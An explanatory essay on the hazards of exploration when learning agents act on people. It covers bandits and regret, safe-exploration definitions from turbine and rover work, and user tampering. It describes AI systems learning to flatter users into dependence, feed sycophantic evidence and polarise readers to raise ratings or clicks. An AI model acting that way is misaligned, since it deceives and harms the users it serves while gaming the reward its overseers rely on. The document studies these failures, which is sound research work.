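# Exploration hazards that are social rather than physical

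## Learning agents that try actions on people

A learning agent is a system that chooses actions, observes the results and adjusts its later choices. The agent usually has to take an action to learn what it does. Taking actions that do not look best on current information, in order to learn about them, is called exploration. Much of the research on the dangers of exploration concerns machines that move, such as robots and model helicopters, but many learning agents act on people. A recommender system chooses which videos or articles each person sees next and learns from what they watch or click. A persuasion system tries different appeals and learns which of them change what people believe or buy. A negotiating agent tries offers and bluffs on a human counterpart and learns from the deals that follow. A chatbot can learn from its users when its developer trains it on their ratings. In any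 of these settings, a failed trial may deceive someone, destroy their trust or do them lasting harm without any instrument detecting it.

Reinforcement learning is the study of such agents. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its basic terms with an imaginary app that plays one video after another. The user can watch each video to the end or swipe it away. The *agent* is the software that picks the videos, and each pick is an *action*. The *state* is the situation in which the agent picks, here a record of what the user has watched and skipped. The *reward* is the number that training pushes the agent to increase, here the total time watched. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state.

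A programmer could write the policy by hand, for instance "play recent videos on the topic this user most often watches to the end". But users would tire of the topic, and the app would never find other subjects they might like. With reinforcement learning, the designers choose a reward, and the agent learns a policy by recommending videos and recording how long people watch.

Designers decide what goes into the state and what counts as reward, and both decisions leave things out. If a user's mood doesn't show in the viewing record, the agent can't distinguish a contented person from a miserable one with the same record. As for the reward, Gilbert and colleagues point out that people presumably do not go on Twitter to spend as much time there as possible.

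### Why an agent takes actions that do not look best

A learning agent observes a reward only for the action it takes, so it can abandon the better action after one unlucky result. Suppose a health app sends each new user one of two messages, A or B, and counts a thumbs-up as a reward of 1 and anything else as 0. Message A would get a thumbs-up from 60% of people and B from 50%, but the app starts with no data, so it tries each message once. Suppose the first reader of A gives no thumbs-up and the first reader of B does. The average reward is then 0 for A and 1 for B. If the app always sends the message with the higher average, it will send B for ever, because B's average will fall towards 0.5 but never reach 0, and A's average cannot change when nobody receives A. The chance of this start is 0.4 × 0.5, or one in five.

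*Exploitation* means using the action with the best record so far, and an agent that only exploits can get stuck like this. One simple remedy is to send the better-rated message 90% of the time and a randomly chosen one the other 10%. Half of the random picks are the better-rated message, so 95% of users get it and 5% get the other. That 5% gives A enough trials for its average to climb towards 0.6 and overtake B's. But the random picks continue, so with 10,000 new users a day, about 500 a day now receive B, even though its average is lower. After a million users, about 50,000 have received the lower-rated message, most of them long after the data had shown which was better. A designer can reduce the random share as evidence accumulates, but can't start it at zero.

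Researchers keep account of this cost as *regret*, the reward that the agent has missed by not taking the best action every time. If m is the average reward of the best action and m₁, m₂ and so on are the average rewards of the actions the agent actually took, then after n users

Regret(n) = (m − m₁) + (m − m₂) + … + (m − mₙ).

Each B in the example adds 0.1 and each A adds nothing, so the daily regret is about 50 thumbs-up.

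If message B instead tells people, falsely, that their symptoms are nothing to worry about, and 70% of readers approve of it, the same procedure identifies B as the better message after a few hundred trials and sends it to 9,500 people a day instead of 500. Sending the honest message now counts as the mistake when regret is calculated. Exploration therefore puts at risk the people who receive the lie during exploitation, as well as the exploratory 5%.

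Better algorithms than the 90/10 rule do not remove this problem. Many follow the principle of "optimism under uncertainty", which Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) use in their analysis in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*. The agent adds a bonus to each action's average reward, with larger bonuses for less certain averages, and takes the action with the highest total. This wastes fewer trials, but the agent can still choose an action because little is known about it. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) judged most exploration methods "blind to the risk of actions".

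### A/B tests, bandits and reinforcement learning

Companies experiment on their users in several ways, and the differences matter for what can go wrong.

In an *A/B test*, an analyst randomly shows version A of a product to some users and version B to others, then compares the results. *Accelerating experimentation at DoorDash with a multi-armed bandit platform* (Huang and Weinstein, 2025) describes the drawback for a delivery company. The analyst fixes the sample size and the split of traffic in advance, so the weaker version keeps reaching its share of users until the planned end date. With 10,000 users and an even split, 5,000 people get the worse message however clear the early results are. The test can establish which version does better on average, on the outcomes the analyst chose to measure. It can harm people if one of the versions is harmful, but somebody wrote both versions, the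 test has an end, and a person can look at the results before the winner goes to everyone.

Companies run so many experiments that it is unclear how closely anyone examines them. According to Meyer, in *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study*, Google was running more than 10,000 experiments a year by 2016, and a user of Microsoft's search engine Bing was taking part in about fifteen on any given day. An analyst who reads the results of one test does not see the combined effect of all fifteen.

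A *bandit* algorithm divides the traffic in place of the analyst. The name comes from a gambler trying to find out which of several slot machines, or one-armed bandits, pays best. In each round the algorithm picks an option, called an "arm", and receives a reward. According to the lecture notes *Bandits*, such an experiment typically starts with random assignment and then gives the more successful treatment to larger and larger proportions of users. The 90/10 rule above is a simple bandit, and it exposes about 500 people in 10,000 to the lower-rated message, compared with 5,000 in the A/B test. Bandits were originally meant to limit this kind of exposure. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) traces the first bandit problems to the design of "ethical" medical trials, which were to produce useful data while harming as few patients as possible. Moving patients towards the arm with the higher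 reward protects them if the reward is their recovery, but there is no such assurance for users if the reward is a click.

A *contextual* bandit also takes in features of each person before choosing, so it can learn which message works on whom. Gilbert and colleagues report that targeted advertising uses this method widely. They regard it as relatively benign because it treats each encounter as separate, and so cannot plan to change a person now for the sake of a later reward. They write that such algorithms "are not optimized to be manipulative". That seems right about manipulation in stages, but a contextual bandit can still find a single misleading message and aim it at the people most likely to fall for it.

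In *full reinforcement learning* today's action changes the state that the agent meets tomorrow, and the agent learns to take this into account. It maximises the *return*, a sum of present and future rewards:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward at the next step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. Suppose each user of the first version of the health app visits twice, and γ is 0.9. Message A earns 0.6 on each visit, for a return of 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.14. Message B earns 0.5 on the first visit, but it leaves people more anxious and more dependent on the app, and on the second visit 80% of them approve of whatever they read. Its return is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.22. A bandit that learns from first visits will choose A, while a reinforcement learner with enough experience of both visits will choose B, because the extra approval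 on the second visit outweighs the loss on the first. This can happen without anyone programming the system to make users anxious.

In practice, the boundary between reinforcement learning and simpler methods is blurred. Gilbert and colleagues wrote in 2022 that many deployed systems still combined predictive models with hand-written rules, partly because a platform with millions of videos has too many possible actions to apply reinforcement learning directly. But when engineers adjust such a system, watch the metrics and adjust it again, the company as a whole is learning by trial and error, which they call "human-driven RL". A bandit can also change the people it acts on, even though its mathematics leaves those changes out. If its messages make users more anxious, the next round of data comes from more anxious users.

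Some companies apply reinforcement learning directly to people, and their precautions give an idea of the risk. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) presents a system that learns how to respond to abuse on a social network. Its developers knew beforehand that they wanted to avoid testing responses on innocent users, so they were able to limit the experiments to accounts that their classifiers had marked as abusive with high confidence. The classifiers' precision was above 90%, so nearly one in ten of the marked accounts could still have been innocent. The experiments showed a substantial overall reduction in harm to users.

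### Autonomous experimentation

In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) gave the name "autonomous experimentation" to experiments that AI systems carry out on users by themselves. They wrote that large experiments on users were not new, but that the particular risks of autonomous ones had received too little attention, even though trials were already under way on a massive scale. They considered the matter urgent because it affected infrastructure on which large populations depend, such as transport and healthcare. Microsoft's project page *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation* (2016) extends the concern to "semi-autonomous" systems and notes that there had been little debate, even among scientists.

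Bird and colleagues raised questions about the design of these systems, their effects on users, and their resistance to some common mitigations. A committee, for example, can read both versions in an A/B test before anyone receives them, but it cannot review an adaptive system's thousandth trial in advance, because the system chooses that trial after seeing the results of the first 999. In the slides for their talk, Bird and colleagues also applied three principles of research ethics to users: respect for persons (protecting their autonomy), beneficence (minimising their risk), and justice (distributing the risk fairly). Consent falls under respect for persons, and *Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data* (2021) holds adaptive experiments to the same standard of informed consent as classic randomised ones.

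Justice is the principle that researchers have managed to express mathematically. Raghavan and colleagues studied the concern that some people bear too much of the burden of exploration. They treated exploration as a burden that future users place on the present one, since an agent would pass over the action that looks best only for the sake of future users. They then asked whether a majority of users can make things worse for a minority. In an example modelled on driving directions, a standard optimistic bandit gave the minority constant regret when it served them alone. When it served everyone, the additional data led to worse decisions for the minority, and their regret grew at least in proportion to the square root of the number of users. In a slight variation, the majority's presence helped the minority instead, and Raghavan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always secure the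 better of the two outcomes.

They also found that if users differ enough from one another, their variety provides the information that the agent would otherwise need deliberate exploration to get. An agent that always takes the action that looks best then does almost as well as any other, and the harm to the minority nearly disappears. All of these results concern regret, however, so they cover people who get bad directions and would rate them poorly, but not people who get a pleasing falsehood.

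### A robot at a wall and a user with a false belief

When a robot exploring a room drives into a wall, a bump sensor closes or the wheels stall, and the agent detects the collision within a fraction of a second. The designer can attach a large negative reward to collisions, and the policy shifts away from them. In their survey, García and Fernández give a similar case from a helicopter control competition, where a crash brought a very large negative reward, so the agent with the highest total score must also have been good at avoiding crashes. They acknowledge that risk in reinforcement learning need not be physical, but the measures of risk they describe, such as the variance of the return, its worst case or the probability of entering an error state, all depend on the harm showing up in the reward or on somebody having marked the bad states in advance.

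Physical and social exploration also differ in who bears the losses. *Gatekeeping Algorithms with Human Ethical Bias* (2018) compares robots that experiment on physical objects with advertising systems that "try out" adverts on individual users, and observes that most experimentation happens online because an extra trial there costs so little. That low cost is only the experimenter's. A team that crashes its helicopter has to pay for a new one, but a company whose advert misleads a customer may well make a sale. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (2018) describes this as an externality, in which the system gains from the experiment and the users bear the risk.

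The person who reads that their symptoms are nothing to worry about is relieved and gives the message a thumbs-up, so the agent records a reward of 1, the highest possible. Three weeks later the symptoms are worse and the person sees a doctor. They may delete the app, or they may never connect the two events. Either way, the agent's record still counts the message as a success, which makes the agent more likely to send it to the next user. Research on safe exploration calls a step that an agent must never take a *fatal transition*, defined as one whose reward falls below a set threshold. Because this message received the highest possible reward, any threshold that ruled it out would also rule out every other message the app could send.

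## What a fatal state is, and why social ones carry no mark

The threshold definition of a fatal transition comes from work on gas turbines. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) wanted an agent to learn to run an industrial plant without wrecking it. They write the reward threshold as τ and call an action fatal in a given state if it has any chance of producing a fatal transition.

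Most of their terms describe states that come before the damage. A state is *supercritical* if no policy starting from it can guarantee that a fatal transition will never occur. A car heading for a cliff is in a supercritical state once the cliff is closer than the car's braking distance, even though the car is still undamaged. A state is *critical* if it is not supercritical but offers at least one action that is fatal or might lead to a supercritical state. All other states are *safe*.

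Strictly, then, "fatal" describes transitions and "supercritical" describes states. The looser phrase "fatal state" comes from later work. *Feature-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning based on State-Transition Models* (2021) uses it for a state in which a catastrophic failure ends the run, and also relaxes "supercritical" to mean that no *known* policy avoids such a failure.

### The gas-turbine simulation

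More fuel gives a turbine more power, but at high output the combustion chamber begins to hum, and heavy humming damages the machine. In the simulation that Hans and colleagues built, the state consists of the fuel level f, between 0 and 1, and the humming h. At each step the agent lowers the fuel by 0.05, raises it by 0.05 or leaves it alone. If f′ is the new fuel level, the new humming is

h′ = max(2f′h, f′/5)

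and the reward is

r = 4f′² − ((h′ − f′/5)/5)².

The first part of the reward is for power, and the second part is a penalty for humming. The threshold τ is −1. Each step multiplies the humming by 2f′, so it grows when the fuel level is above 0.5 and shrinks only when the level is below 0.5.

Suppose the agent starts with no fuel and no humming and raises the fuel at every step. The equations give these values towards the end of the climb:

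| Fuel | Humming | Reward | Kind of state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.58 | 2.55 | Safe |
| 0.85 | 0.98 | 2.86 | Critical |
| 0.90 | 1.76 | 3.14 | Supercritical |

At 0.85 the agent can still avoid a fatal step. If it cuts the fuel at every step from there, the reward sinks to about −0.23 and then recovers. At 0.90 every sequence of actions leads to a fatal step. Cutting the fuel at every step, for example, gives rewards of 2.57, 1.70, 0.26 and −1.99, and the last of these is fatal. Yet the move to 0.90 gave a reward of 3.14, well over twice the 1.166 per step that the best possible policy averages in the long run. Hans and colleagues say the particular difficulty of their simulation is that many states that look safe by their current reward already lead inevitably to damage.

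Their agent avoids these states with the help of two components. The *safety function* estimates, before the agent tries an action, the lowest reward that would follow if the agent took the action once and then retreated. The *backup policy* carries out the retreat. A plant's existing controller can serve as the backup policy if it is safe, and the one in the simulation simply raises the fuel at levels up to 0.4 and lowers it otherwise. Where no such controller exists, the agent can learn one from the rule

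Q(s, a) = min over s′ of min[r, max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)].

Here s′ is any state that may follow when the agent takes action a in state s, r is the reward for that step, and a′ is the agent's next action. Q is the worst reward still to come, assuming the agent always picks the action whose worst case is best. Under this rule no gain can make up for a disaster, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning adds rewards up, so a large enough gain can.

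Hans and colleagues tried the scheme once with the existing controller as backup and once with a backup policy learned from a teacher's run of 324 steps. Both times the agent explored a large part of the possible states without a fatal transition, and the data were good enough for a learning algorithm to reach the optimal average of 1.166. The learned backup policy was less safe than the controller, so the agent using it turned back sooner and explored less.

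It worked because humming eventually lowers the reward. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) observes that this approach ties risk to reward. Marking certain outcomes as errors in advance separates the two, but the paper notes that the agent must then encounter those errors repeatedly before it can estimate the risk.

### The ability to return

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety as the agent's ability to get back, regardless of reward. For example, a skier avoids a valley with no lift because there is no way back up, however pleasant the descent. Most exploration algorithms assume that the environment is *ergodic*, which means that some policy leads from any state to any other, so the agent can eventually recover from any mistake. A helicopter's environment is not ergodic, because the helicopter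 cannot recover from a crash.

Demanding a certain return would rule out almost everything, because a run of bad luck can always break a machine. The definition of a supercritical state has this weakness, since it asks for a guarantee. Moldovan and Abbeel ask only for a probability, the *safety level* δ. They call an exploration policy πₒ *δ-safe* if there is a return policy πᵣ such that

E_β E_{s₀, πₒ} [ E_{S_T, πᵣ} [B] ] ≥ δ.

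In the formula, B is 1 if the agent ever gets back to its home state s₀ and 0 otherwise, so the inner expectation is the probability of getting home from S_T, the agent's state when its operator recalls it at time T. The middle expectation averages this probability over the states that exploration might have led to, and the outer one averages over β, the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works. Hans and colleagues rely on the best available estimate of the environment, and Moldovan and Abbeel show that ignoring the uncertainty in it can make an unsafe policy look safe.

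The order of the symbols matters too, because one return policy must work in every environment the agent considers possible. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example with two equally likely environments. Each has a way home, but the routes differ and the agent cannot tell which environment it is in, so it should not set out. A company that has offended a customer may be in the same position, knowing that either an apology or a period of silence would restore the relationship, but not which.

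Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is *NP-hard*, so no known algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time as the problems grow. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by turning a standard logic puzzle into a map where the way home is open only if the puzzle has a solution. In practice, they use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. This guarantees safety but rules out some safe policies.

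In a test of the method, a simulated rover explored two square kilometres of Mars, where it could go down slopes of 45 degrees but climb only 5. With δ set at 0.98, the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain more than twice as much as an unrestricted explorer, which soon got stuck in a crater. The experimenters had their own reason to be cautious, because a stuck rover stops producing data. That reason is missing when a user cannot stop using an app, because the user then produces more data than before.

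Moldovan and Abbeel also explain why a designer can't just list forbidden states. They describe two policies that start in the same state, take the same first action and pass through the same second state. One is safe at a level of 0.8, while the other goes on to repeat a further action and is certain to reach a dead end. Nobody can label the first action or the second state safe or unsafe, because that depends on what the agent does next and how many times. This may be the paper's most useful result for exploration on people. A flattering reply may be harmless once but not when repeated a thousand times, and a reviewer who judges replies one at a time can't take the number into account.

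### What unlimited exploration leads to

An agent that explores too little can settle permanently on the worse action, as the health app did after one unlucky result. Some theorists have therefore looked for agents that are *asymptotically optimal*. In any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, such an agent eventually earns as much as any agent could from the position it has reached. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that this much exploration endangers the agent.

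The theorem's main assumption, called "No Heaven", is that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward for ever, where rewards lie between 0 and 1. If an agent is asymptotically optimal in the strong sense, then any given event definable from its history of actions, observations and rewards will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible, meaning that after some time the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring it about. For agents that are optimal only on average over time, the slightly weaker conclusion is that the event happens or stops being *regularly* accessible.

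The proof uses a lemma that such an agent keeps trying every course of action. Suppose it gave up on one after a hundred attempts. Some computable environment matches the real one up to that point but gives maximal reward forever after the hundred-and-first attempt. An agent that must do well in every computable environment cannot ignore that possibility, so it tries again. If each attempt has a chance of at least ε of causing the event, the chance that the event has still not happened after n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

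Cohen and colleagues apply this theorem to the event "the agent gets destroyed". An asymptotically optimal agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. They count the second outcome as incapacity, since an advanced agent in the real world would need to be very limited to have no means of self-destruction. The result concerns damage to the agent, not to people. Someone could try to extend it by choosing "a user is harmed" as the event, but it would then cover only harm definable from the agent's own records. It would also still hold if the agent became unable to harm users, for instance because they had all left. The theorem also doesn't specify when the event would happen. Simple methods such as sending a random message 10% of the time are not asymptotically optimal in environments this general, so the theorem does not show that the health app must eventually try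 everything.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) imagine two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell"). Oddly, an agent that lands in Hell counts as asymptotically optimal, because all its remaining options are equally bad and it can do no better from there. Both papers let the agent consult a mentor instead of finding out for itself.

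### Flattery under both definitions

In an example with invented numbers, a chatbot talks with one user and learns from the user's ratings. A candid reply earns a reward of 0.6. A flattering reply earns 0.9, but each one has a probability of 0.05 of making the user dependent on the chatbot. A dependent user rates every reply 1.0 and never recovers. Real dependence has degrees, but the example is simple enough to apply both definitions to it.

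No threshold on the reward picks out flattery:

- If τ is 0.6 or lower, no transition is fatal, and every state counts as safe, including dependence.
- If τ is above 0.6 and no higher than 0.9, the candid reply is fatal and the flattering one is not.
- If τ is above 0.9 and no higher than 1.0, both replies are fatal, and the only safe state is that of a user who is already dependent.

The backup rule does no better. The worst reward that can follow from always being candid is 0.6, and from always flattering it is 0.9, so an agent that maximises the lowest future reward will flatter. In the turbine the backup policy reduces the fuel, but here it adds to the flattery that causes the damage. An ordinary agent that prefers the higher reward will also flatter, and after a hundred flattering replies the chance that the user is still independent is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%.

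Recent theory has the same gap. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) distinguishes approaches that put a separate constraint on the agent from approaches in which reward is the only objective. In the second group, which includes the paper's own approach, an irreparable error is either an extremely negative reward or a trap with poor reward. Liaw and Plaut remark that an agent in such a trap "clearly cannot obtain high reward". That is true of a surgical robot that has killed its patient, but the chatbot with a dependent user obtains the highest possible reward. In the terms of Cohen and colleagues, dependence is a heaven, so the example breaks the assumption of their theorem, although they report that the conclusion holds for all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without that assumption.

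The return criterion does limit flattery. Suppose the home state is an independent user and the experiment ends after a fixed number of replies. (Moldovan and Abbeel normally let the recall time be random, which would change the count.) Candid replies don't affect the chance of returning home, and each flattering reply multiplies it by 0.95. The chance is 0.95⁴ = 0.81 after four flattering replies and 0.77 after five. At a safety level of 0.8, the agent may therefore flatter four times but not five, whether over an evening or a year.

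That is an improvement, but a safety level of 0.8 means something different for people than for rovers. If the chatbot flatters each of a million users four times, about 185,000 of them become dependent, yet the policy is still δ-safe for each user taken separately. Raising δ to 0.98 rules out flattering a user even once. The designer also has to decide whether the "system" is one user or all of them. If the home state requires that no user is dependent, the chatbot may flatter only four times in total across the million users.

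The calculation also takes 0.05 as known. To estimate it, someone would have to flatter many people and count how many became dependent, which means harming some of them and recognising the harm.

Another problem is that the criterion rules out every lasting change, good or bad. A child who has learned to read cannot unlearn it, and a person who has left a violent partner may never want to return. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) interprets Moldovan and Abbeel as defining a fatality as a state from which one cannot return to the start. That definition works well enough for a helicopter that starts on the ground in working order, but people often start in situations they would be glad to leave for good.

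A definition for people has to draw on each approach. A *social fatal state* is a harmful condition of a person or a relationship that the agent caused and cannot reliably reverse. The requirement that the agent cannot reverse it comes from Moldovan and Abbeel, with "reliably" replacing δ. A friend or a doctor may still help the person recover, but the agent cannot count on that when it plans its experiments. The requirement of harm comes from Hans and colleagues, who use the reward to identify it. Without the reward, the agent needs another way to tell that a condition is harmful.

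The obvious fix is to give the agent a second signal for harm. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes the usual setup, in which the environment returns a cost as well as a reward at each step, and the agent maximises reward while keeping the total cost below a limit. The limit normally applies to the expected total, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that individual runs can still exceed it. A policy could therefore meet the limit on average while doing a few users great harm. If each step into dependence cost 1 and everything else cost 0, the chatbot would have a reason to hold back, but a person or instrument would have to report each of those steps when it happened. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) covers the case where nobody has defined the constraint and the agent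 must learn both the cost and the limit from people's preferences. That helps only if the people who supply the preferences can see the harm and would object to it.

### Why nothing marks the harm

The designers of the turbine simulation could limit humming because they could measure it, knew roughly how much was too much, and saw the damage within a few steps. Dependence, false belief and lost trust differ from humming in several ways, and each difference makes the others worse.

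Harm to people can raise the reward. The chatbot example assumed this, but there is also evidence of it from real use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude by *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average for all three kinds of risk.

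The ratings looked different where there were signs that the harm had happened. Users who had acted against their values, for instance by sending a message that the assistant had drafted and then regretting it, gave ratings well below average, while those who had taken on false beliefs gave ratings above average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the first group had noticed the harm and the second had not. The comparison is limited because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Still, it suggests that a reward based on ratings falls when people recognise a harm and may rise when they don't.

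Often no other signal can replace the reward, because the state that matters is in someone's mind. Sharma and colleagues measured the *potential* for disempowerment mainly because a transcript seldom shows what a person values. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) studies agents that operate a computer and must repair damage they have done. It assumes that every state of the system is already labelled harmful or safe. This is reasonable for files and settings, since one can check the disk to see whether a file is still there. A chatbot has only what the user types, and a dependent user may write the same "thank you, that's perfect" as a contented one.

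Many of the effects also come late. The scheme of Hans and colleagues can handle a delay if the agent is still recording when the damage occurs. The turbine's damage came four steps after the mistake, and the safety function could learn from it because the agent recorded the low reward. With people, the record may end before the effect appears. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone can follow an assistant's advice, come to regret it and never return to the conversation to say so. The agent then has a good rating followed by silence, just as it would from a satisfied user who needed nothing more. The experiment also continues during the delay. The health app was sending its false reassurance to 9,500 people a day, so if the first symptoms get worse after three weeks, nearly 200,000 people will have read the message before the first of them has reason to complain.

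Small influences add up, so there may be no single fatal step. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a mathematical model. A perfectly rational user starts out undecided between a truth and a falsehood. In each of 100 rounds, the user voices an opinion, the chatbot replies with one piece of evidence, and the user updates correctly, assuming the chatbot picks its evidence impartially. But the chatbot sometimes picks, or makes up, whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced. Each piece of evidence shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5, but 1.5¹² is about 130, so twelve more replies for the falsehood than against it take the user from even odds to more than 99% confidence.

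Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated conversations at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, users almost never reached 99% confidence in the falsehood. They did so significantly more often when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and half of them did when every reply was. Real users may be more stubborn or more gullible than simulated ones, but the model does show that the harm can build up without any one reply being much worse than the others. The modellers chose the 99% threshold as a level of confidence at which someone might act dangerously on a false belief. They could read each simulated user's confidence at every round and count how many passed the threshold. Nobody can read a real user's confidence this way, and finding a substitute measure is itself a research problem.

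Asking users whether they were harmed is the best available check for many harms, but it fails when the harm has changed the person judging it. Among the users in the Claude study who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most of the users who acted on false beliefs expressed continued belief rather than regret, so a survey would have recorded them as satisfied.

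Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that this is more than a measurement problem. In their example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob currently rates this at −100 and wants the system never to do it, even if he would later come to enjoy it. Once converted, he rates the same material at +100 and always wants to be shown it. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead, because the later ratings soon outweigh the first bad one.

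Suppose the system could sense Bob's state of mind perfectly. Carroll and colleagues observe that adding this to the model would not settle what the system should do, since no policy is best by the standards of both the earlier and the later Bob. Using the earlier Bob's standards seems right in this story. But they note that the influence can seem welcome in a different story with exactly the same numbers, and that always deferring to the earlier self would require the system to keep Bob a conspiracy theorist if he had started as one. Whether the changed Bob is in a social fatal state therefore depends partly on whose judgement counts, which the rewards and transition probabilities do not determine.

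## Recommender systems that learn by changing their users

A recommender has an incentive to change a user like Bob only if it optimizes for later rewards, and some companies now train recommenders on rewards that include what users do after the next click.

### How a recommender explores

A recommender has to show a new video to some people before it has data on who likes it. One way to do this is to make some choices at random. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a ranking system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. For each viewer and creator, the system chooses a weight that moves the creator's videos up or down that viewer's list, and it sometimes picks this weight at random.

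Recommenders can also reserve places for new items. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes a recommender for Kwai in Brazil with a separate quota for "cold-start" videos, which have little or no viewing history. Such quotas guard against a tendency to show fewer new videos. When Kuaishou let the system in *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) handle every request from a small test group, views of cold-start videos fell by 44.7% on the main app and 36.7% on its lighter version.

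When a recommender tries out a video that the viewer doesn't like, the viewer usually loses only a few seconds before swiping past it. The harm can be much greater if the video changes what the viewer wants next, and a recommender that learns over a long horizon will also learn from that change.

### From recommendation to preference to click

A system scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by understanding its users better or by making them easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, named the second effect *auto-induced distributional shift*, meaning a change in an algorithm's incoming data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. On a news site, inflammatory articles might drive moderate readers away, or they might change the interests of the readers who stay. The effect can also be welcome, as when an alarm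 that warns drivers of collisions changes its own data by preventing them.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trace the path by which a recommender could profit from changing someone. They imagine two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest and the other because friends appear in the photos. The recommender's records of the two are identical, yet an article on national politics will appeal more to the first. A causal model therefore needs a variable for the interests that the recommender cannot observe, which they write as θ. Interests affect clicks, and what people read affects their interests, so one path through the model runs

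recommendation now → θ → later clicks → later reward.

The designers want the agent to earn reward by choosing articles that suit the user's current interests, θ. But the agent can also earn reward by changing θ, if its recommendations can shift those interests and the shift brings in more clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering *learnable* when both conditions hold. An agent *exploits* it if its policy differs, in at least one state, from the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later interests. This second definition covers influence in any direction, whether the agent polarises people or gradually introduces them to jazz because they will listen for longer.

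In *reward tampering*, an agent interferes with the function that calculates its reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most proposed remedies for this don't work for recommenders, because the agent changes the user and leaves the reward function intact. Several remedies require that a user's hidden interests not affect the agent's next observation, but a recommender needs that effect to learn what anyone likes. One remedy that might work is to model a user's interests at the start and reward the agent for the clicks this model predicts, whatever the user does later. But a user who became interested in politics independently of the recommender would then keep getting recommendations based on their old interests. Carroll and others have begun to estimate which preference shifts a recommender has induced, but Kasirzadeh and Evans consider the problem unsolved.

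A recommender can also change people without any incentive to do so, as the contextual bandit does in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024). In *Influencing Bandits* (2024), the designer's stated aim is to shape a population's tastes, and the paper works out the best policy for doing so. So evidence that a recommender has changed its users does not show that it learned to change them to increase its reward.

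### An agent that polarises its users

To find out whether an agent would learn to tamper, Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation. The agent recommends 30 political articles to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and receives a reward of 1 for every click. It sees how many articles it has shown from each source and how many the user has clicked, but not the user's probabilities of clicking, which start as follows:

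| Simulated user | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

One rule makes tampering possible. Whenever a left-wing user receives a right-wing article, the rule multiplies their probability of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, until the probability reaches 0.75. The rule works in reverse for right-wing users. It is loosely based on a finding from social media research that seeing a lot of the other side's content often made people more partisan.

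Suppose the factor is always 1.2. Thirty left-wing articles would earn an average of 12 clicks from the strong-left user. If the agent shows four right-wing articles first, those four earn only 0.4 clicks in total, but they raise the user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles from 0.40 to the limit of 0.75. The other 26 left-wing articles then earn 19.5 clicks. The agent's discount factor γ was 0.999, so late clicks counted for almost as much as early ones. An agent with γ at 0 would gain nothing by showing the right-wing articles first.

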